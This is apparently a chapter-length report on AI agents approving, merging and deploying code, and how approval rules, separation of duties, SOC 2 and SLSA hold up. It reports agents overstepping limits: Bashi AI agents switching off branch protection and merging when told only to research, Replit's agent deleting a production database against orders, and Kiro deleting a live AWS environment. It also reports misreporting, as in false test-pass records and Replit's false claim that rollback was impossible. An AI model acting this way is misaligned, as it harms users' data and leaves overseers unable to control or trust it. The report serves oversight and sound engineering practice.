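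The headline figure of 58% is harder to interpret. Phamous and colleagues say it is the share of all pull requests that merge without a human reviewer, but in the trial, 57% of *low-risk* pull requests skipped review, which would be a smaller share of all pull requests. The 58% may come from a later period or cover only low-risk changes.

It is also unclear who performs these merges. Phamous and colleagues write that an agent "reviews and merges" the pull requests, but the trial they describe automated only the approval, and they mention engineers merging when their work is done. If an engineer still decides to merge each change, Vercel would have removed only the human reviewer, and the agent that wrote the code is tool-like for that merge.

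### Intercom's automatic approvals

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases. An AI reviewer evaluates 60% of all pull requests and approves 19.2% with no human reviewer. Code typically reaches production 12 minutes after it merges, which leaves little time to catch a mistake.

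The reviewer consists of several agents with separate jobs. One checks whether the description of the problem is clear, another whether the change does what its author intended, and others look for logical errors or safety problems. In a test on old pull requests, the reviewer objected to a one-line wording change that seemed harmless but contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

The reviewer does not approve large pull requests, which encourages engineers to split up their work. Engineers can ask for a human review of any change, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

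Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of the changes that the AI approved. In a sample that small, the true revert rate could still have been as high as about 3%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, the automated system reviewed, approved and shipped 497 changes that Claude wrote. Intercom calls these changes "fully autonomous". If they were merged without an engineer deciding on each one, the agent was not tool-like for those merges, even though an engineer remained accountable for the result.

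Other companies have reported similar results. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates says that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents from its first 500 AI-approved pull requests, and that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI reviewer that is the only reviewer for some low-risk changes, and credits Intercom as an influence. These accounts probably make the practice look more successful overall than it is, because companies whose trials went badly have less reason to write about them.

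Auditors do not seem to be a major obstacle. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding the system, and says an AI approval gives them the same evidence as a human one. Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance standards require a consistent process for approving changes, but not necessarily a human reviewer. They add that 52% of human approvals at Vercel used to have no documentation, whereas every pull request now has a written risk assessment.

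### Why the revert rates are not a fair comparison

Intercom says it reverts AI-written code about a tenth as often as human-written code. It reports revert rates of 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code on the backend, and 0.22% and 2.00% on the frontend.

Intercom cites these figures in support of AI approval, but they compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it. If agents drive 93% of pull requests and the AI reviewer approves 19%, people must still approve roughly four-fifths of the agents' work. Human review may therefore explain much of the low revert rate for AI-written code.

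Even directly comparing AI-approved and human-approved changes would be misleading if the AI reviewer got the easier ones. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. When people approve all of them, the company reverts 0.5% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. It then lets an AI reviewer approve 600 of the easy ones.

| Who approves | Pull requests | Reverts | Revert rate |
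|---|---|---|---|
| People approve everything | 800 easy, 200 hard | 14 | 1.4% |
| AI reviewer, if it is as good as people | 600 easy | 3 | 0.5% |
| AI reviewer, if it lets through twice as many bad changes | 600 easy | 6 | 1.0% |
| People, once the AI reviewer takes 600 easy changes | 200 easy, 200 hard | 11 | 2.75% |

If the AI reviewer is as good as human reviewers, its revert rate is less than a fifth of theirs because it reviews no hard changes. If it is twice as bad, the company's total rises from 14 reverts to 17, but the AI reviewer's revert rate is still much lower than the human reviewers' rate.

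The same selection effect could distort Intercom's figures for authorship, because people now write only a small share of its code and may be left with the work that agents do badly. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* raises a similar objection to Intercom's figures: if AI approves more of the easy changes, the human revert rate rises even though nobody's work has got worse.

A fair comparison would use changes of similar risk, as Vercel tried to do, or the total for all changes before and after the policy. Intercom reports one such total, downtime from breaking code changes, which fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Intercom's engineering improved overall, but the policy may not be the reason, because the company changed much else over the same period and the AI reviewer approves less than a fifth of the pull requests.

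### Anthropic's tiers

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges. Clinton says the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Anthropic sorts whole codebases by risk, and some have strict human approval processes.

Elsewhere, several AI reviewers with narrow tasks examine each pull request. Clinton says these reviewers don't share biases or blind spots, though they might if they all run on Claude.

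Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample that favours riskier changes. Sampling is better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Clinton doesn't give the percentage reviewed, but if people checked 5% of approvals at random, a single bad change would go unchecked 95% of the time. If the AI reviewer made the same mistake in 50 changes, the sample would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Some changes may reach users before people review the sample.

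New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, where they only post comments, and Clinton's team tests them by trying to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

The Claude Code team reduced human review gradually. Cat Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that people reviewed everything at first. The team then stopped requiring human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching every issue in them. This took more than six months. Code owners still approve changes to critical parts, such as the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model.

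An AI reviewer's record of catching every issue includes only the issues that somebody found. Once humans stop reviewing changes, the team has fewer ways to discover what the AI reviewer misses, so incidents become an important source of evidence. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the tests for future versions of the reviewer.

Spargo describes three tiers of review at Anthropic. Updates to written instructions may need no human approval, ordinary product changes may need one reviewer, and the riskiest changes may need two. That would involve people in more merges than Wu's account suggests, though rules may differ between teams.

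Anthropic reports that the Claude Code team more than doubled its merged pull requests from June to September, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. ITPro reported that Anthropic told customers Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process", so the figures also can't isolate the effect of AI approval.

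In another Anthropic project, a human approved every change. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August in which Claude looked for causes of delay, wrote fixes and monitored their deployment. The team merged more than 3,000 changes and reported no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks. It put risky changes behind feature flags so engineers could switch them off quickly, and released the riskiest to employees first.

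So a team can require human approval and still merge a great deal of code. But the engineers had more than 150 conversations with Claude running at one point, and it is unclear how closely they read each change before approving it.

### Testing after the merge

The volume across Anthropic is much larger. Merges to its main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic published *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, which explains why it replaced Git, the standard version-control system, with its own system, Scion.

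If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of 30,000 changes a day, review would take 2,500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 300 people. Running tests fast enough is also difficult, because at this rate a new change joins the merge queue about every three seconds.

@IT's Japanese account, *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, explains that Anthropic can no longer lock the whole repository while the queue merges a change. The company instead concentrates on automated tests between merging and deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the resulting conflicts.

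This makes the merge less decisive. Two changes that work separately can break something together, and under this system both may be on the main branch before a test reveals the problem. That is tolerable if the tests before deployment are good, because they can catch the fault before it reaches users. It is riskier for a company that deploys every merge automatically.

### What "final approval" means at Anthropic

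When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said that humans still decide whether to approve pull requests. Clinton writes that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack, merges more than half of all code while engineers focus on directing the work and "owning final approval". But he also describes automated approvals, of which people check only a sample.

These statements conflict if "final approval" means that a person approves each change. They are consistent if it means that engineers decide which code needs a person's approval and remain responsible for the rest. In Chung and Hassan's terms, engineers are then accountable for changes that none of them has endorsed. The March statement is easier to explain, because it described what Code Review could do, and Anthropic has since added a separate product that approves changes.

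On some Anthropic teams, a person does approve each change. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion*, the company says that the Scion team still reviews every change to that system, but examines the intent of each change instead of reading every line. But Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team is trying to reach a point where people don't need to be in the loop.

The share of code that Claude Tag merges doesn't show how much of it people approved. Engineers may have approved some of those changes and only an AI reviewer may have approved others, but Clinton doesn't say how often each happens.

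### More changes and more incidents at Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring production systems, also set out to double its engineers' productivity with AI. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 a day in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Unlike Vercel and Intercom, it had no automatic approvals. One of its agents can write a change without supervision, but a person must start the task and the result still goes through human review.

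Incidents increased anyway. The table compares two quarters of 2026 with the average quarter in 2024. The last column shows the growth in incidents divided by the growth in pull requests.

| Period | Pull requests | Incidents per quarter | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 1.0× | 18.5 | 1.0× |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 2.5× | 32 | About 0.7× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 2.5×, after adjusting for unusual weeks | 53 | About 1.2× |

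Honeycomb concludes that incidents rise roughly in line with the number of changes. Its figures fit that only loosely, since incidents rose by two-thirds between the two quarters while the number of pull requests stayed about the same. Some faults may have taken months to cause incidents, or the earlier quarter may have had fewer incidents by chance.

Honeycomb didn't use automatic approval, so that can't explain the increase. But the company's experience suggests that a low revert rate doesn't rule out a rise in incidents. If a team merges twice as many changes and the same proportion cause incidents, it has twice as many incidents to deal with. Honeycomb says the extra incidents put real strain on its teams, though none was a spectacular failure caused by AI.

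Intercom's fall in downtime is consistent with this, because a company can have more incidents but recover from each one faster. Honeycomb aims for roughly that, trying to keep each failure small rather than expecting the number of failures to stay flat.

Honeycomb is holding off on automatic approval. It first wants written rules that an AI reviewer can check, access for that reviewer to the background information a person would have, fast tests, and monitoring that links a production problem to the pull request that caused it. It also wants a way to keep engineers informed about changes they no longer review.

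Honeycomb warns that without such preparation, a company could automatically approve every pull request under 20 lines and report the same 19% as Intercom. That rule would have approved Codex's faulty 19-line change to wavesurfer.js.

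## Agents that approve and merge through people's accounts

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can misuse a system alone. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, says the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. In one version, the two-person rule, one authorised user takes the first step and a different one must take the second. Required approvals apply this idea to code. If a colleague must approve the £50 delivery fix, a careless or dishonest developer can't change what customers pay unless someone else agrees.

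NIST defines the rule in terms of users, and computers identify users by their accounts, so the rule works only if each account represents one person. An early version of SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, defined strong authentication as the kind that "maps back to a specific person". Auditors make the same assumption. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, guidance from an audit firm, lists enforced peer review as a way to involve at least two individuals in every code change, but GitHub can check only that two accounts took part.

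When colleagues had little reason to share a login, two accounts usually belonged to two people. But a developer may now run several local agents through one account, and any of them could approve a colleague's pull request. GitHub then records that two people agreed to the change, although one of them may never have seen it.

### The repository at Bashi AI

Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, studied this problem in his own team. The startup was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor reports on a company's controls over its systems and customer data. Manji and two engineers shared one GitHub repository. His agents ran on his machine and used his account, which could approve changes, merge them and edit branch protection.

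The team merged 786 pull requests in twelve weeks. Manji linked 657 of them to agents, through explicit markers or by inference. He set aside 63 pull requests from a bot that updates the project's dependencies and divided the other 723 into three periods.

| Period | State of the approval rule | Merges | Passed Manji's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, until 27 September | Administrators could merge without a valid approval | 391 | 103 |
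| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | The rule covered everyone, but the team suspended it for some merges | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | The rule covered everyone on the main and production branches | 273 | 267 |

To find out whether an agent was using his account, Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions, which include the commands the agents issued. In the transition and enforced periods, agents submitted all 88 approvals that his account gave to the engineers' pull requests and made nearly all of the account's merges.

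The transcripts cover only Manji's machine, so they can't show whether agents also submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts.

### One merge that passes and one that fails

A merge passes Manji's test if, before the merge, someone other than the author had approved the exact revision merged and a required check had passed on it. If an agent added a tax change to the delivery fix after a colleague had approved the fix, the merge would fail the test.

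Eight pull requests from 14 October include examples of both results. Agents had restyled the product's front end in a stack of pull requests, where the lowest, #1337, targeted the main branch and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, from the top down, to collect all the changes in #1337.

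The first of these merges put #1345 into the branch of #1344, which gave #1344 a new revision. Nine seconds later, the agent merged #1344. The engineer had approved the old revision, and the tests on the new one hadn't started.

| | #1344, into a working branch | #1337, into the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the merged revision | None | 17:51:59 |
| Required check on that revision | Started at 17:27:29 | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 |
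| Merge | 17:16:56 | 18:06:44 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Five more merges failed in the same way. Only the top pull request passed, because nothing had merged into it. Branch protection covered only the main and production branches, so it didn't stop the six failures.

The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, then had to meet the rules for the main branch. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval of #1337 because its contents had changed. The pull request merged only after the engineer approved it again and the tests passed.

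The tests on the other six also eventually passed, so the early merges seem to have done no harm. Manji thinks it is reasonable to combine a stack on working branches and review the result, which is how the team meant its rules to work. Still, the engineer may have reviewed 56 files together less closely than they would have reviewed each part separately. GitHub also credits Manji with seven merges that an agent planned and carried out.

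Where branch protection applied, it handled changes made after approval well. In the transition and enforced periods, GitHub cancelled 106 outdated approvals on 84 pull requests. All but one of those pull requests had a new approval by the time they merged.

### The 71 approvals

In the enforced period, all 263 merges into the main branch passed the test. The table shows whose approval they rested on.

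| Account that gave the only valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by an agent | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with markers of an agent's work | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such markers | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%, for which the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. In 57 of these, an engineer's agent had also worked on the change. GitHub's record shows two colleagues agreeing on each change, even if one agent wrote the code, another approved it and no person read it.

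Manji may still have read some of the changes and told a session to approve them, in which case the agent only carried out his decision. Most of the approvals went through a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed on the exact revision. The transcripts contain a preliminary review by a model but don't show whether Manji read the code.

Manji can't say from memory which decisions he made himself either, and he kept no record of them. The argument that a required approval keeps an agent a tool depends on its third premise, that a person decides whether to approve. That premise is unproven for these 71 merges and could be true of all of them or of very few.

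The other 192 merges are better supported, but a person may not have read the changes carefully. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

A person still makes the decision, and this may be a sensible division of work, but someone who checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code under review, such as real data or boundary values. In one review, a test that had passed on the platform failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. A reviewer could test the delivery fix by placing an order for exactly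 £50.

GitHub's record can also leave out part of a person's decision. On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that the team fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

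### When agents changed the rule

The argument's fourth premise is that the agent cannot change the rule that restrains it. But at Bashi AI, the account that agents used to approve and merge changes could also switch off branch protection.

On 25 September, one agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session reversed the change. That session and the agents working under it merged nine pull requests with administrator powers, then restored the rule after a little over two hours. None of the ten pull requests merged that day had an approval.

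The transition period began three days later, and 18 of its 59 merges failed Manji's test. In one of these merges, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged the change and restored the number ten seconds later. Under a recorded emergency change that began on 30 September, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. Fourteen of the 18 merges received an approval afterwards, and the other four never received one.

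While the rule was off, the team relied on its merge script to check the tests. On 1 October, the script recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary of each pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. But the false record would have misled anyone who relied on it later.

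Manji describes the merges made during the transition period, while branch protection was suspended, as deliberate exceptions, so they aren't evidence that agents were trying to escape control. An administrator could have made the same changes to branch protection by hand, but every such change in the transcripts came from an agent session, so the fourth premise is false.

The premise remained false in the enforced period, because the agents' credentials could still have suspended the approval and testing rules. After 3 October, the transcripts show no further suspension of either rule, only changes to a separate requirement that a branch be up to date before it merges. The perfect result on the main branch therefore depended partly on the agents, and whoever instructed them, not suspending those rules.

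An outsider would have trouble finding these gaps. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so a ten-second suspension leaves no sign there. Manji reconstructed the changes from the transcripts and the team's change log, without GitHub's audit log. Agents had helped write the change log, which also contained the four false passes. The transcripts would not show any rule changes made through GitHub's website.

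On 19 August, an agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third, although it had been told only to research and report. The team discovered this through a routine query rather than from the agent's report. The stricter branch protection would not fully prevent a repeat, because an agent using the lead's account can still merge anything that has an approval.

Manji also counted 45 standing corrections that the team wrote for its agents between 21 September and 8 October. A technical mechanism fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were only text. A model helped classify them, and nobody independently repeated the classification.

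### How far the case applies elsewhere

Bashi AI is just one startup, with three people working in one repository, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents and chose which incidents to record, and he manages the two engineers he surveyed. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. Outsiders can't inspect the transcripts or the product's code, although Manji plans to release his analysis scripts and summary tables.

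These limits are serious, but they only slightly weaken the main finding, because Manji had little to gain from reporting that he can't say who decided on 71 approvals from his own account. The case shows that a team can satisfy an approval rule this way, but not how often other teams do.

Agents have used people's identities in other projects too. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped turn a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. At first, agents on developers' machines made commits under the developers' names without marking them as agents' work. The project later set up separate identities for agents. Markers and agents' account names identify 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) as agents' work.

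Public data have similar errors. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev had labelled as human-written. That figure misses any agents that left no sign. Both examples concern who wrote the code, so they give little evidence about who approved it.

BlueFlag Security, which sells software for controlling agents, says that most of the developer identities agents use have administrator permissions, as reported in Help Net Security's *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* (2026). It also says that in more than a fifth of organisations an agent has merged code with no person involved. BlueFlag benefits if companies find this alarming, so its figures need independent confirmation.

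In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the documentation and terms for several coding agents, along with GitHub's controls. They point out that an approval records an action by someone with authority, but not what that person understood. This gap between an approval and a decision existed before agents, because people have always been able to approve changes they haven't read. At Bashi AI, the record couldn't even establish that a person had taken part in the approval.

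### What SOC 2 requires

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 covers changes to software and other systems. According to Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, the steps it requires include authorising, testing, approving and implementing changes in a way that meets the company's objectives. The criterion doesn't specify that a person must approve each change.

The accompanying guidance, called points of focus, was revised in 2022. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* explains that the revision emphasises separation of duties, so that no one can approve or test their own work. But EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that whether a point of focus applies depends on the circumstances. A company therefore has some freedom to choose its controls, and Bashi AI chose a colleague's approval and a passing check.

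Manji expects an auditor to examine changes that reached production. By the study's cutoff, 43 of the 71 merges had done so. All 43 passed the test, and he expects the auditor to read their approvals as his own, although no one knows who made those decisions. The auditor would not examine the six stack merges that failed the test, because they went only into working branches.

Intercom's auditors knew that an AI was approving changes, so Intercom's favourable account of them doesn't settle Bashi AI's position. Manji proposes that a company disclose approvals that agents submit and record that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision. No auditor has tested this proposal.

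Cloudaware's *CC8.1-13 Provides for Changes Necessary in Emergency Situations* describes a point of focus that calls for a process for authorising, testing and approving urgent changes. Approving the emergency merges afterwards might satisfy such a process if the company had recorded the emergency, but four of the transition merges never received a later approval.

### What SLSA requires

SLSA is stricter about who may approve. In version 1.2, released in November 2025, SLSA (2025) added requirements for managing source code. At the highest level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an approval that an agent decided on alone would not count.

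Several other SLSA requirements apply to what happened at Bashi AI. The agreement must cover the final revision, as it must under Manji's test. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, so the engineer's approvals of the stack could not have justified the merge into the main branch. SLSA also tracks whether a control has operated continuously. If anything enters the branch while the control is off, even for only ten seconds, the period of continuous operation starts again.

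SLSA defines the reviewers as people, but the platform identifies them by their accounts. Farrag and Saber observe that SLSA and similar systems show that a step took place and which named identity performed it, but not that a person reviewed the change. If agents use people's accounts, a platform could mistakenly certify two-person review when only one person took part.

### Separate identities and stronger rules

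The most useful remedy is to give each agent its own identity and give approval credentials only to people. Manji cites another project, athanor, which moved its agent to a separate GitHub App in October after finding the same problem. GitHub (2026) also made such identities easier to set up in June, when it introduced agents from partner companies that a team installs as apps and an administrator enables.

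In October, GitHub (2026) let agents built with its Copilot development kit make requests on behalf of an organisation, without a signed-in user's credentials. This identity covers the agent's use of Copilot and who pays for it, but doesn't determine whose account submits a review.

Giving an agent a separate identity also doesn't stop it from approving changes. *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub released narrower permissions for apps on 13 October. But Manji's study, submitted eight days later, still describes opening and reviewing pull requests as a single permission. The team therefore needs a rule about whose approvals count.

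Like Anthropic's guide, Manji suggests requiring approval from code owners who are all people. This works only if agents can no longer use the owners' accounts. If Bashi AI had named its technical lead as a code owner and changed nothing else, an agent could have given the required approval through his account in all 71 cases.

A team that keeps a developer's token on the laptop where an agent runs has the same weakness, even if the agent also has its own identity. The approval must come through something the agent can't use. A note in which an agent names the person who decided is also weak evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not that person made the decision.

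Requiring someone other than the person who pushed last to approve the latest changes would have helped less. In many of the 71 cases, an engineer's account may have pushed the code before the lead's account approved it, which would satisfy the rule. In some, the lead's account made the last push by updating the branch. Manji hasn't tested whether GitHub would have rejected those approvals.

GitHub doesn't let developers give the required approval for work they asked Copilot to do. That rule wouldn't have helped either, because it covers GitHub's own cloud agent, and Bashi AI's agents worked through ordinary accounts.

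The fourth premise needs a different remedy, which is to let only people change branch protection. Extending the rules to administrators isn't enough if an agent has administrator permission, as the events of 25 September showed. SLSA defines an administrator as a human, and SOC 2 has a separate criterion on giving each user only the access their role needs. An agent that writes and merges code has no obvious need to edit the rules. If an emergency requires suspending them, a person can do it and record the reason.

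Giving agents separate identities may also show how few people take part in a change. Under SLSA, a change is acceptable if its uploader and reviewer are two different trusted people. An agent that uploads under its own identity isn't a person, so on a strict reading, two people must review its change. At Bashi AI, two of the three people would have to review every change an agent uploads.

A team could argue that the developer who directed the agent is the real uploader, but it would need a record of who that was. SLSA also allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies. It defines a trusted robot as automation that acts in explicitly defined contexts and whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts does not fit that definition well.

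Three days after the study's cutoff, Bashi AI had adopted none of these four remedies. Its agents still used the lead's account, and the last-push rule was still off. Before the auditor tests the company's controls, Manji plans to give the agents their own identity, require approval from human code owners, turn on the last-push rule and let only people change the protection settings.

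## Deploying to production and changing live systems

Suppose a colleague reads the £50 delivery fix and approves it from an account that no agent can use. Customers still pay for delivery until the fix reaches production. An agent with the right password could also change what they pay without committing anything to the main branch.

Changes reach production by three routes.

| Route | What sets it off | Where a person can stop it | Does a human merge requirement cover it? |
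|---|---|---|---|
| A merge that deploys automatically | The merge | Before the merge | Yes |
| A deployment that a person must release | That person's approval | Before the merge, and again before the release | Yes, and the release adds a second decision |
| Direct action on live systems | A command sent with cloud or database credentials | Only where the agent or the provider asks for confirmation | No |

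The argument that an agent remains a tool if its changes require approval assumes that the agent can affect the running product only through the protected branch. That can be true on the first two routes, which pass through the repository, but the third route makes it false, even if the agent never uses the credentials it holds or could find.

### When merging deploys the code

If a team deploys every change merged into the main branch, anyone who can merge can also deploy. An agent that can merge the delivery fix can change what customers pay without holding any production keys, because the deployment workflow starts after each merge and uses its own keys. A team that checks only who holds its production keys would overlook this agent.

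The same is true of pushing if the branch that deploys has no protection. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company Railway lets administrators restrict an environment. Other members then can't see its variables, logs or configuration, but they can still deploy to it with `git push`. This suits developers who need to ship code but have no reason to see passwords. Hiding the production passwords from an agent therefore doesn't keep its code out of production.

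If auto-merge is also on, approving the pull request may be the last step a person takes. A colleague who approves the delivery fix at five o'clock is then also deciding to merge it and release it to customers, possibly without realising it. Anthropic's tests between merging and deployment leave more room to catch a mistake, but passing them doesn't mean a person has decided to release the change.

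### Holding a release for a person

A team can separate the two decisions with a GitHub environment. Suppose the shop's deployment job refers to an environment called "production", which accepts only the main branch and names two reviewers. The delivery fix then goes through these steps:

1. The merge starts a workflow, which builds and tests the new version.
2. When the workflow reaches the deployment job, GitHub checks which branch it is running on. It would refuse a job from the agent's side branch.
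3. One of the two reviewers approves the job, which then receives the production keys and deploys the fix.

Without a limit on which branches can deploy to an environment, an agent that can edit workflows could add a deployment job to its own branch and release code that nobody had approved or merged. Required reviewers could prevent this, but they would have to notice that the code came from the wrong branch.

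These controls work only if the agent can't get the keys elsewhere. If there is a copy in the repository's general secrets or in a file on a developer's laptop, the agent could use it to deploy without the reviewer's approval. An agent with an administrator's credentials may also be able to force a deployment.

The person reviewing a deployment may know less about the changes than the person who approved the merge, because one release can combine many changes. In Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*, an Amazon engineer says every deployment was manual when he joined the team behind Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, in 2023. Engineers filled in lists of commits, summaries and links to tests by hand, and several leaders had to approve. He thinks this gave everyone a false sense of security, but he gives no incident figures from before or after the team changed its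 process.

### Staged release and rollback

The Ring team automated its deployments but kept human review of pull requests. Each new version must now pass integration and load tests before it moves to the next stage. It then goes to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%, which is called a canary release. If monitoring shows a problem, the pipeline automatically rolls it back.

Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and a new version breaks the checkout completely. If the team notices after half an hour, a full release has lost 5,000 orders and a 1% canary has lost 50.

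A canary is much worse at catching the delivery mistake. If one order in 200 comes to exactly £50, there is a 78% chance that none of those 50 orders does. Even if one did, it would look like an ordinary purchase with a delivery charge and wouldn't trigger a rollback. Staged release protects customers better from crashes than from code that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, so it can't fully replace someone who knows what the shop promised.

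The Ring team also puts new code behind feature flags, which can hide deployed code from customers. Engineers write a checklist only when they turn a flag on, and one flag may cover dozens of commits. An agent could therefore deploy code continually and remain tool-like with respect to the release, as long as only people can turn on the flags.

A rollback restores code but not data. Going back to yesterday's version of the shop doesn't refund anyone or bring back a deleted table of orders. This is one reason the third route can do so much damage.

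### Replit's agent and a shared database

Replit lets people build and publish apps by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's production database after nine days of work.

The agent could reach live data because the development and published versions used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing code, eleven times in capital letters.

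The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and he recovered the data himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr calls the claim a lie but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may just have been wrong, but Lemkin would still have lost his data if he had believed it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. He also announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

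Requiring a human to merge changes would not have helped, because the agent deleted the records with database commands, which don't go through a merge. Giving the agent a separate database would have prevented the loss, as long as it had no credentials for the live one.

Replit's agent could once change production data directly, but according to Replit's *Development and production databases*, it can now only read a copy. It can still alter the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and Replit applies the same alteration to production when the user next publishes the app. Before doing so, Replit flags anything that could remove data and asks the user to approve.

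That person can still make a mistake. If the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, publishing deletes the column's data. Some older apps may still use one database for both purposes, and the documentation explains how to check.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour AWS outage in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the outage said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

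The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in parts of mainland China. Neither Rosner-Uddin nor Amazon mentions any lost data. Employees said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and that nobody required the usual approval from a second person.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A role with the wrong permissions could have caused the same trouble with any tool or without one. Amazon stressed that the outage hit one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It didn't mention deleting or recreating anything, so it neither confirmed nor denied what the four people said Kiro did.

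The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because either narrower permissions or a gentler repair by Kiro would have prevented the harm. Amazon is right that access controls were the thing to fix, but the agent's choice also mattered, since few engineers would delete a live environment to solve a problem like this.

Amazon also told Rosner-Uddin that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The broad permissions explain why the deletion could succeed, but not why nobody stopped it at the authorisation prompt. The engineer may have turned the prompts off or approved the deletion without thinking it through. The agent would be tool-like for that step only if the engineer approved the deletion.

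The dispute over a second incident is harder to settle. Employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event affected only an internal system.

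If the reported account is right, a human merge requirement would not have prevented the December outage, because Kiro used the operator's permissions on the live environment. Amazon's main remedy was mandatory peer review for production access, which applies required approval outside the repository. This would keep the agent tool-like on the third route if a colleague reviewed each action, but reviewing only the grant of access would leave the agent free to act for as long as the access lasts.

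A team could also make such changes through the repository. The Ring team defines its servers and other infrastructure in code, so deleting an environment can become a proposed change that a colleague reads before it takes effect. This offers little protection if the agent still has credentials to delete the environment directly.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

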